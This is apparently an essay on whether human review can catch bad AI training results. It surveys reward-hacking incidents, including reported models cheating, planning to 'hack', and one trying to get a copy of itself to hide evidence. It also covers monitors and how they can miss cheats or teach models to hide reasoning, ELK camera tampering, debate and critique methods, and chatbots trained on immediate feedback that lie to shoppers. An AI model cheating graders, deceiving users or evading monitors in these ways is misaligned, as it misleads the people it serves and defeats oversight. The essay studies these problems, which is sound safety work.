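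The outcome was conspicuous, because any security engineer who had read the messages would have raised the alarm, but it came to light through a crash rather than a review. OpenAI then closed the routes the models had used, but the models were still inclined to look for others. Rogero also claims that continued training reinforced this search for weaknesses. That is plausible because successful cheating raises scores, but the timeline alone does not prove it.

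### Passing tests and satisfying people

Cheating is an extreme case of a wider gap between work that passes a test and work that a person would accept. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. It never saw the tests that people had written for the original solutions, and about 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points) passed them. METR staff read 15 of the agent's solutions, four of which had passed, and judged that none was ready for the project to use.

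One of the four solutions that passed had a fault in its core function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix such a solution, compared with 1.3 hours to do the original task. The sample was tiny, and the judges were METR's staff rather than the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept.

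METR (2026) later recruited four maintainers from three projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by AI, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 changes written by people that the projects had already accepted. They did not know which were which. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human changes, so METR adjusted for their strictness. Even after that adjustment, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points higher on the automatic tests than in the maintainers' reviews.

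Some rejections were for style, and others were for code that broke something else or failed to fix the problem. METR points out that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. Most of these faults are very different from Bostrom's perverse instantiations, but they show that a person who reads the work finds many problems that the tests miss, including some plain failures. A system trained only on the tests gets no signal about the problems they miss.

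Outside training, the share of work that people read has fallen in at least one mid-sized company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, at a software firm whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026 the average developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The total number of pull requests had risen 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold.

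| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review containing a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

About half of all pull requests were still approved without comment, so even when a person's name was on the review, there was often no sign of what they had examined. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say it cannot rule out faults that nobody has found yet.

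The firm reviewed ordinary work, not training results, and it was unusually keen on AI, with no limit on what its developers could spend on the tools. Its managers also had a reason to care about each change, since they were going to use it. AI developers have much less reason to read any single training result, since they will usually throw it away.

### Letting other models look

Defenders of the objection can reply that the looking need not be done by people alone. A second AI model can read every record and pass suspicious ones to a person, and a random audit can check what the model missed. In the worked example, suppose that such a monitor catches 90% of the 5,000 cheats and wrongly flags 1% of honest results. It would flag

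4,500 + 99,950 = 104,450

results, of which about 4.3% are real cheats. Reviewers who spent their 50,000 looks on a random selection of the flagged results would see about 2,150 cheats instead of 25. If developers also withheld the reward from every flagged result, most of the remaining cheats would go unrewarded too, at the cost of 99,950 honest ones.

Real monitors have had some success. Rogero reports that the software company Cursor had a model audit 731 records of Claude Opus 4.8 working on a programming benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful cases, the system had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. Many systems also write out their reasoning before they act, which can make them easy to monitor. During training, OpenAI recorded a model planning to skip the actual work whenever the input was empty, in reasoning that ended "Let's hack." METR (2025)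 found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to tell that the model had used the clue.

Monitors also have to sample if reading everything is too expensive. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers training in which the reward is based on a rubric, a written list of criteria. Its two simplest monitors read three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced training steps, or 48 in all. If one in ten results contains a cheat, 48 random examples have a 99.4% chance of including at least one. If one in 2,000 does, the chance is 2.4%. A monitor that reads so few examples would probably catch frequent cheating but miss a catastrophe that happened only once.

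A monitor can also share the blind spots of the system it reads, especially if the same developer trained both on similar data. Random audits by people guard against this because they don't depend on what the monitor flags. If developers use the monitor's alarms in training, the system may learn to hide its reasoning while it continues to cheat.

The incidents OpenAI reported include attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If developers see less cheating in a future model, METR writes, they may have removed the tendency or only taught the model to evade detection. Tests before release cannot determine which, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

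## Can reviewers tell a good result from a bad one?

Sampling and monitors can put a result in front of a person, but that person still has to judge it. Anyone can judge a paralysed face, but even a careful reviewer may accept a bad result when it is a proof in number theory, a new drug molecule or a large change to a bank's software. Three obstacles can cause this, and each has its own remedy.

| Obstacle | Example | What would help |
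| --- | --- | --- |
| The reviewer lacks the expertise | A proof that only a few specialists can follow | A specialist, or an explanation that others can check |
| The reviewer sees a report or sensor reading, not the thing itself | A camera picture of a locked vault | Access to the vault |
| The result is too large for the time available | A proof of more than 1,000 pages | More time, or a way to check it without reading it all |

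None of them applies to a paralysed patient whom the reviewer meets in person.

Training can still work when reviewers often make mistakes. Let t be the share of good results that reviewers accept, and f their false positive rate, the share of wrong results that they accept as right. If an accepted result earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, good results earn t on average and wrong ones earn f. The advantage that training gives to good results is therefore

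t − f

For the paralysed face, f is close to 0 and the advantage is close to 1. If reviewers accept 60% of good results and 50% of wrong ones, the advantage is only 0.1, but it still favours good results, and developers can make up for the weak signal by collecting more verdicts. If reviewers accept 70% of both, the advantage is zero, and collecting more verdicts won't change that.

### The diamond in the vault

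*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) isolates the problem of judging a result that people can see only indirectly. It comes from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make powerful AI safe. In its best-known example, a diamond sits in a vault that people can see into only through cameras, and an AI operates a complex set of controls that can spring traps on a robber. *Consider trying the ELK contest*, a post on the EA Forum, gives a short version of the story.

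The AI uses a model to predict what the cameras and other sensors will show after any given sequence of actions. A planning program then searches for a sequence whose predicted pictures look good to people, which here means they show the diamond in its place. Some of these sequences stop the robber. In others, the robber takes the diamond and somebody tampers with the cameras or puts a fake diamond where the real one was. The fake-diamond variant appears in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

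Reviewers base their verdict only on the picture, so they give the same mark to any two plans that lead to the same picture, however expert they are and however carefully they study it.

But the AI may have the information that the reviewers lack. To predict what the camera will show after a robber tapes a photograph over the lens, the model has to take the photograph into account. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge, and ask how developers could get at it. An obvious method is to train an extra component, a reporter, that uses the model's internal workings to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" Developers would reward it for correct answers in cases where they know the answer themselves.

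Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One translates what the model has worked out about the diamond, and the other predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe and gives that as its answer. If people labelled 10,000 cases correctly, both reporters would get all 10,000 right. They disagree only when the cameras have fooled people, and then the people's labels are wrong too, so training on those cases would favour the reporter that repeats human beliefs. In Yudkowsky's argument about smiley faces, two rules likewise fit every example and differ on the cases nobody has labelled.

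Developers can weaken the example by opening the vault now and then. Suppose that honest guarding succeeds 90% of the time and earns 0.9 on average, while tampering always produces a good picture and earns 1. If inspectors enter the vault in a random 1% of cases and give a penalty of 10 when the diamond is missing but the picture showed it in place, tampering earns

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89

and honest guarding, which never incurs that penalty and still earns 0.9, becomes the better policy. In training, where developers usually control the whole test environment, such inspections are often possible. Christiano and colleagues want a method that would work in the worst case, including tampering too sophisticated for any inspector to recognise, and inspections offer no protection there.

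Reviewers could recognise an empty pedestal as easily as a paralysed face, so the problem in the vault example is their access to evidence, not their judgement. The smile example would have the same problem if a developer judged smiles from photographs. Similarly, a developer who judged a cancer treatment only by the number of active cases might mistake the patients' deaths for a cure. But hospitals also count deaths, and anyone assessing a cure would ask for that figure. A catastrophe leaves traces in many places, so to hide one, a system would have to control every source of information that reviewers might consult.

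### Seven hundred manuscripts

Reviewers can't always tell whether a mathematical proof is right, even though all the evidence is on the page. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research-level problems of First Proof, a challenge written by leading specialists. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such work is hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI later concluded from experts' feedback that at least five attempts were probably correct, but that another, which it had been confident about, was wrong.

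Eight months later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by an unreleased model. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Reading the manuscripts takes much longer. Many run to more than 100 pages, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports, and the list of summaries alone fills about 40. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

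Expertise did not always help. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that he would have binned it had he received it as a journal editor. Other readers were more positive, and one found that the papers he examined cited earlier work better than he expected.

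OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a single sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI also corrected 14 more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), drawing on *Scientific American*, credits outside experts with finding the sign error, whereas Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits the company's internal audit.

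Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but that figure counts only the errors found so far. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Unlike a paralysed smile, these errors are hard to see. A reader can't recognise a wrong sign on page 60 without following the argument that leads to it.

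OpenAI was more cautious with a later result. At the end of October it announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that physicists use to describe particles. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), the proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI is withholding it while five physicists try to convince themselves that it is correct. This avoids releasing a faulty proof but leaves the checking to five people.

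### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematicians had trouble checking long proofs well before AI wrote any. In 2013 Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired proof ran to more than 500 pages. A formal check confirmed it only in November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

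For a formal check, a person or an AI system writes both the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean. Each step of the proof must be basic enough for a computer to verify mechanically, and if any step fails, the proof fails. The people running the check must also make sure that the file contains no unproved assumptions and no use of Lean's "sorry" keyword, which stands in for a missing part of a proof. Once a proof has passed, nobody needs to read it to know that the theorem is true, but a mathematician must still confirm that the formal statement of the theorem and its definitions express the intended problem.

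Someone still has to read that statement, though. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Hindustan Times gives a lower count, 127 of the 372 problems (34%), and Quanta Magazine says about a third. The counts may differ because OpenAI was still adding proofs, or because they use different units. By every count, more than half of the results lack a machine check. The three withdrawn papers belonged to a group without Lean proofs, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*.

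A successful check does not show that the accompanying paper is right either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true. Their deliberately faulty proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the correct value is 1. The right factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate the faulty argument into Lean, it used the right factorisation, and the proof passed. Anyone who saw only the successful check could have concluded that the written argument was sound.

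Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the proof OpenAI announced in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four additional derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI has said its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

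When training a mathematical AI, the check is still an excellent way to grade whether a fixed statement is true. Its false positive rate is close to zero even when the proof is too long to read. But it doesn't reward clear or accurate papers, so training a model mainly on such checks would do little to teach it to write them.

Formal checking is also becoming much faster. In May 2026 Meta claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks, but the work was full of errors. In September, Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts accepted the result. By November, the company said, the same job took 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math then formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, and reported 96 minor errors in 47 published papers. Human reviewers had presumably missed them.

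This supports the objection wherever developers can write down exactly what they want. Outside mathematics and some kinds of software they seldom can, because, as Russell argued, nobody knows how to list everything that matters. For example, there is no Lean statement for "the patient is well". Even in mathematics, checking written proofs is laborious and error-prone for humans, and AI systems are not reliable judges of advanced material, so Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* uses open problems whose solutions a program can verify.

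### Judges who had already done the research

AI research has no equivalent of Lean. A study can contain working code, neat graphs and a sensible-looking conclusion and still fail to answer its question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference, and gave each paper's central question to AI agents, which had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The people who had written the original papers, and so had unusually relevant expertise, then graded the results.

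The agents did all the engineering without human help, but made no substantial progress on either question, and the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with a different model, had a similar outcome. Kirgis and colleagues had the original authors review the results because ordinary blind review is overstretched and inconsistent, and reviews are often poor.

The study suggests that people can recognise inadequate research when they have spent months on the same question. However, the study covers only two papers, and researchers may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. The larger problem is that this arrangement does not extend to training, because a developer would need a human team to answer each question before the AI tried it. That would be impossible for questions no human team can answer.

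### Critiques

Scalable oversight is meant to help reviewers judge work they could not judge unaided. One approach is to have a model point out faults, because a fault is usually easier to confirm than to find. A reviewer might need an hour to discover that a summary leaves out an important event, but only a minute to check a model's claim that it leaves out the fire described in the source's fourth paragraph.

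In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether criticisms written by a model help people find flaws in a text. One model wrote short summaries that answered questions about a passage, another model criticised them, and people looked for flaws with or without the criticisms. People found about 50% more flaws when they had the criticisms, which also helped with summaries that other people had written to be deliberately misleading. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, although their own answers were harder to criticise. The researchers also found signs that models could recognise flaws that their criticisms left out.

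*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), later applied the method to code. Contractors inserted faults into code written by ChatGPT and described each one as if they had just discovered it. The researchers then trained a critic with RLHF, using people's comparisons of its criticisms. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the critic's comments to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, but it reported some faults that did not exist. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many real faults as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

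Critiques may be particularly useful for catching grotesque outcomes that reviewers would not recognize on their own. For example, a system asked to make people smile might propose a drug that acts like tetanus toxin, which can lock the facial muscles into a grin. A reviewer who knows no pharmacology would see only a chemical formula. If a critic adds that the drug would cause lasting facial spasms, the reviewer can tell that the proposal is bad and needs a pharmacologist only to confirm the claim.

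A critic can't help with facts it has no access to, so one that sees only the vault's camera pictures is no better off than the reviewer. Its complaints can also be wrong. The *Information Age* author asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model, about the October manuscripts, and it described at least one of the high-profile results as a serious hallucination. A reader who doesn't know the relevant mathematics can't tell whether the older model caught an error or failed to understand the newer one.

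### Debate

Critics can mislead, so another method gives the reviewer two models that disagree. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie when the opponents were equally able.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues tested whether judges could pick the correct answers to questions about long stories they had not read. Two models that had read the story argued over several rounds, one for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one. They could quote from the text, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the answers. A weaker AI model acting as judge was right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without the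 debate.

These figures translate directly into the strength of the training signal. If a judge picks the better of two answers with probability a, the right answer earns a on average and the wrong one earns 1 − a, so the advantage of being right is

a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1

Debate raised this signal from 0.20 to 0.76 for the human judges and from about zero to 0.52 for the model.

However, the experiment by Khan and colleagues removed only one kind of ignorance. The judges could understand the stories but hadn't seen them, and the checked quotations gave them excerpts that nobody could tamper with.

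In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, adding mathematics, programming, logic and image interpretation. All the judges were AI models. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time, on every task. But it was clearly better than letting the judge answer unaided only where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results were mixed on the other tasks, where the judge had all the material but was less capable than the debaters.

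*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) recorded what judges believed before the debate, so that researchers could separate the debate's effect from what the judges already knew.

| Judge | Accuracy before or without debate | Accuracy with debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, on stories they had not read (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 88% |
| A weaker model, on the same stories (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 76% |
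| People, 2026 study | 41.3% | 57.61% |
| GPT-5.2, in one setting of the 2026 study | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, in the same setting | 85.26% | 78.95% |

The human judges in the 2026 study improved by 16 percentage points, a gain unlikely to arise by chance (p = .028), but they were still wrong about 42% of the time. The study also claims that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.56% to 58.43%, but there is no statistical evidence for this (p = 1.0). Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's improvement narrowly passed the usual threshold for statistical significance and Claude Sonnet 4's decline narrowly missed it, so debate sometimes helps AI judges and may sometimes harm them.

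People who were highly confident after a debate were more often right, and those who began with little confidence gained the most. Developers could therefore give more weight to confident verdicts and send doubtful cases to someone else.

### When the system gets stronger

These experiments leave open whether AI help for reviewers improves as quickly as the systems that need supervision. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models write better criticisms, and Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters lead judges to more accurate answers. In both cases the help improved too. Kenton and colleagues saw the same effect, but smaller.

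The outlook is worse if the supervisor falls behind. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat supervision as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, and rate both with Elo scores, which chess players use to predict results. In the standard Elo formula, the chance that the weaker player wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the gap between their ratings. A gap of 400 points gives the weaker player about one win in eleven. Engels and colleagues gave the players separate ratings for general ability and for skill at each oversight game, because a model can be good at most things and still bad at spotting a liar.

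Engels and colleagues then considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted supervisor of one stronger still, and so on. Shorter steps are individually safer, but each extra step is another chance to fail. To use invented figures, one long step might succeed 40% of the time, while four shorter steps at 85% each would all succeed 52% of the time, and ten very short steps at 92% each would all succeed only 43% of the time. The best number of steps lies somewhere in between, and they worked out how to find it.

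Across a total gap of 400 points, they calculated these success rates:

| Game | Success of nested oversight |
| --- | --- |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding the secret traitors | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further when the final system is stronger. These are estimates from games between language models, and a developer could also use tools, random inspections and several supervisors at once. Even so, a method that fails about half the time in its best case is far from a guarantee, and this counts against Pope and Belrose's suggestion that each generation of AI could help control the next.

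Debate may still be useful in training itself, where a modest advantage repeated over many verdicts can be enough. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines a setup in which a weak judge sees a problem, a stronger model's answer and a critic's argument about that answer, and the judge's verdict becomes the reward. Its main finding, as the title states, is that debate helps. However, the advantage has to be positive on the particular kind of result being judged, and an average over many tasks can hide a kind that the judge reliably gets wrong.

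Of the methods described here, machine-checked proof depends least on the gap in ability between system and reviewer, because a computer verifies each step the same way whoever wrote it. Recognising a conspicuous outcome also depends little on that gap. A reviewer can see that a paralysed face is a bad result however capable the system that caused it, although a more capable system can describe the plan that leads there in terms fewer reviewers understand.

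## What if the harm appears only after the result has been judged?

The objection's first premise is that the bad outcome occurs while developers are still scoring results. If a treatment kills patients a year after reviewers approve it, the reviewers were partly predicting its effects, and the deaths never affect the reward. In a similar, well-documented medical case that didn't involve AI, doctors judged drugs by an early sign and learned only later that the drugs were killing people.

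### The drugs that steadied the heart

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that people who had many badly timed extra heartbeats after a heart attack ran an unusually high risk of sudden death. They also had drugs that stopped the extra beats. In *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (US National Institutes of Health, 2018), the cardiologist Mike Lauer recalls that doctors therefore wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions. A few doubters wanted a trial, but many doctors thought one would be unethical because they considered it obvious that the drugs worked.

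The doubters prevailed, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first tried up to three drugs on each of 2,309 patients and checked the effect with a Holter recorder, which records the heartbeat continuously. In 1,727 patients, or 75%, one of the drugs suppressed the extra beats. Only these patients went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them to their drug or a placebo. Everyone in the main trial had therefore already passed the test that doctors had been relying on.

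Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, accounted for the bad news, which came after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia, plus cardiac arrests that patients survived | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on encainide or flecainide were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. In a fuller count, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 people on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The investigators could not explain the difference.

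These deaths were visible but hard to recognise as failures of a drug, because some people die after a heart attack whatever their doctors do. At the trial's rates, a doctor with 20 such patients would expect 0.6 deaths in ten months without the drugs and 1.5 with them, a difference no individual doctor could tell from bad luck. Milder events gave no warning either, since fainting, heart failure and further heart attacks were about equally common in the drug and placebo groups. Comparing deaths in the two groups revealed the danger. Pratt and Moye (1990), in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, point out that earlier drug-company data on more than 3,000 patients had given no sign of it.

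Suppose that developers in 1988 had trained an AI to recommend treatments and had scored each recommendation by the Holter recording. Training would have made the AI more likely to prescribe encainide, and the reviewers would have had no reason to object. Later deaths would have been an unconstrained quantity in Russell's sense, so training could have pushed them to any level that improved the score.

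A defender of the objection can fairly reply that people did discover the harm and that doctors gradually changed their practice. But discovering it required comparing treated patients with untreated ones, and the favourable verdict had almost prevented that comparison, because doctors who were sure the drugs worked saw little reason to withhold them from anyone.

### Foresight and hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in AI training, where an AI adviser, unlike the drugs, can talk to its evaluators and influence the forecast its mark depends on.

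Liang and colleagues start from the idea that advice is useful or harmful mainly through what people do with it. Let s be the true state of the world, such as which features a television has, and let z be what the customer has in mind after talking to the AI. EU(s, z) is the benefit that such a customer can expect when the world is in state s. It adds up the benefits over the next N steps, counting later ones slightly less. Two values then follow, with each sum running over all possible states:

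foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ P(s | w) × EU(s, z)

In the first formula, b(s | z) is the probability the customer assigns to state s. In the second, P(s | w) is the probability a separate model of the world assigns to s, using its own information w. The formulas are otherwise the same. The AI's words change z and therefore b, so the AI can raise the foresight value by making the customer more hopeful. Its words cannot change P if the separate model never sees the conversation. The customer's state of mind still affects the hindsight value through EU, as it should, because a misled customer buys the wrong thing.

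Liang and colleagues prove that looking further ahead brings the evaluator's verdict closer to an ideal one. When they compare two policies, the error from stopping after N steps is at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the factor by which each step's benefit counts less than the previous one's, and r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible benefits in one step. With γ = 0.9 and benefits between −1 and 1, the bound is 6.3 for N = 10 but only 0.09 for N = 50.

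The proof is less reassuring about delayed harm. If a step is one month and γ is still 0.9, a death five years later has a weight of 0.9^60, or about 0.002. The error shrinks partly because the formula gives distant harm so little weight. Developers who care about a delayed toxin in a cancer preventative would need a γ very close to 1, and would have to look much further ahead for the same accuracy.

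### An adviser that sells televisions

The main experiment uses a chatbot that helps a customer choose one of three products. The chatbot can see a table listing the price and eight features of each product, some of which are unspecified. The customer, who cannot see the table, has one absolute requirement and sometimes also wants the lowest price. Liang and colleagues built similar tests for restaurants and online courses.

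They measured the customer's true utility, U, by a simple rule:

- U = 0 if the customer buys nothing.
- U = −1 if the product does not meet the requirement.
- Otherwise, U is the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price the customer paid.

In one example, the customer needs a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture. Televisions A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) have it, while the resolution of B ($1,010) isn't stated. Buying C scores 1,438/1,438 = 1, buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77, and buying B scores −1 unless it turns out to have 8K. A model trained on the customer's immediate reaction said that B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. A model trained with hindsight recommended C.

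A second example shows why training would favour a false claim. None of the three televisions has 8K resolution. An honest adviser says so, the customer buys nothing and U is 0. The model trained on immediate reactions claimed that two of them had it. Suppose that the customer is 90% sure this is true and expects a utility of 1 if it is. The customer's foresight value is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

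while the purchase is actually worth −1. If these values take the place of r in the reward-model formula from the first section, the customer prefers the dishonest adviser to the honest one about 69% of the time. A customer who learns what the television can do before choosing prefers the dishonest one only about 27% of the time. Immediate feedback therefore strengthens the lie and hindsight weakens it, although the conversation is the same in both cases.

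To train the chatbots, Liang and colleagues had a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, play a customer who talked to two shops, decided whether to buy, and chose the shop it preferred. With ordinary feedback, the model chose right after the conversations. With their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, it first received a simulated outcome, such as whether the product it had bought met the requirement. Each task used 10,000 such comparisons for training.

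Ordinary feedback made satisfaction rise steadily while true utility fell. For one small model, Llama-2-7B, satisfaction ended at 0.97 and true utility at −0.71, both on a scale from −1 to 1. Only an unsuitable purchase gives a utility below zero, so at least 71% of the customers must have bought something that failed their one requirement. With simulated outcomes, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but true utility was higher, at 0.18.

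These figures come from a method that scores the model's new answers with a reward model, as in the loop described in the first section. A second method, which adjusts the model directly from the recorded comparisons, did less damage with ordinary feedback, ending at −0.51. This suggests that the gap grows as training optimizes more effectively for the verdicts.

The benefit did not depend on an excellent simulator, since utility still reached 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model supplied the outcomes. The benefit also extended beyond shopping, which bears on the objection's fifth premise. Although the training covered only shopping, a Llama model's average score on a set of tests for invented facts was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after ordinary feedback and 0.50 after hindsight feedback.

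### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person had a requirement, questioned one of the chatbots through a menu of prepared exchanges, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. The regret rate comes from the buyers' final choice to keep or return the product.

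| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings differ by 0.05 and the second by more than a point, so a developer who collected only the first would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. Users' ratings in real products are nearly always of the first kind, and such ratings contributed to the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025.

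However, most of the evaluators in the study were not people. Llama-3.1-70B supplied all the training verdicts for the main results, simulated the customers and predicted the outcomes. Liang and colleagues checked it against human judgement in ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each. The model chose the majority's preferred shop every time, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement, because a model that matched the majority only 74% of the time would still do so in all ten about 5% of the time. The human shoppers also spent about five minutes on an imaginary purchase, so they lost nothing if they regretted it.

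Liang and colleagues report a more instructive failure. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them and cost $950, option B also had them and cost $770, and the table did not specify whether option C did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that only A met the requirement. The customer bought A, received adjustable racks and would have been content, although U was only 770/950, or 0.81. In this version of the training, the simulated outcome covered only the product the customer bought, so nothing penalised the chatbot for hiding the cheaper machine.

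A simulation is also limited to the information available to the simulator. In the television example, the answer was in a table. No such table existed for encainide in 1988, and a model trained on the medical literature of the time would probably have predicted that suppressing the extra beats would save lives. Simulated hindsight would have stopped an AI from persuading its reviewers that the drug worked, but they already believed it did.

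### Waiting for what really happens

Judging real outcomes would avoid this problem. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that RLHF has from the start collected quick comparisons with little connection to how people later use an answer, and that such judgements can mislead when the consequences come late. But waiting for outcomes would slow training. The heart trial took about ten months to produce its result, and if each round of training had to wait that long, 100 rounds would take 83 years. Developers could collect thousands of outcomes at once, but those outcomes would describe an old version of the system by the time they arrived. Medicine has the same difficulty, which NIH gives as the reason researchers use early signs such as blood pressure and tumour size. Trials that use these signs are faster and cheaper, and need fewer patients.

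For short delays, a system can learn from a quick provisional score and correct it later. *Retroactive Advantage Correction* (Raj, 2026) describes a method for verdicts that arrive several training steps late because a test is slow or a result is waiting for a human reviewer. Training continues in the meantime, and when the verdict arrives, the method adds a limited correction to the next parameter update. For example, if a result first scored 0.9 and a reviewer later gives it 0.2, the correction pushes in the opposite direction by up to 0.7.

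Raj proves that, under certain assumptions, the corrections cancel the error if all of them eventually enter the training. Otherwise, the remaining error grows in proportion to the share that never does. In a small artificial problem, the method reduced the error by a factor of up to 47.9 and took less time than waiting. This could help when reviews are delayed by hours or days. It cannot help when no one ever gives a verdict, as when a patient dies five years later and no one connects the death with the advice. Correcting the parameters also does not undo permanent harm.

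Even when a late outcome arrives, someone has to work out which decision caused it. If an agent takes 200 actions to complete a task and receives one final reward, the adjustment formula gives every action the same credit or blame. When one bad action ruins the attempt, training also discourages the other 199. These errors tend to cancel out over many attempts, because the good actions also appear in successful ones, but rare actions seldom appear often enough for this to happen.

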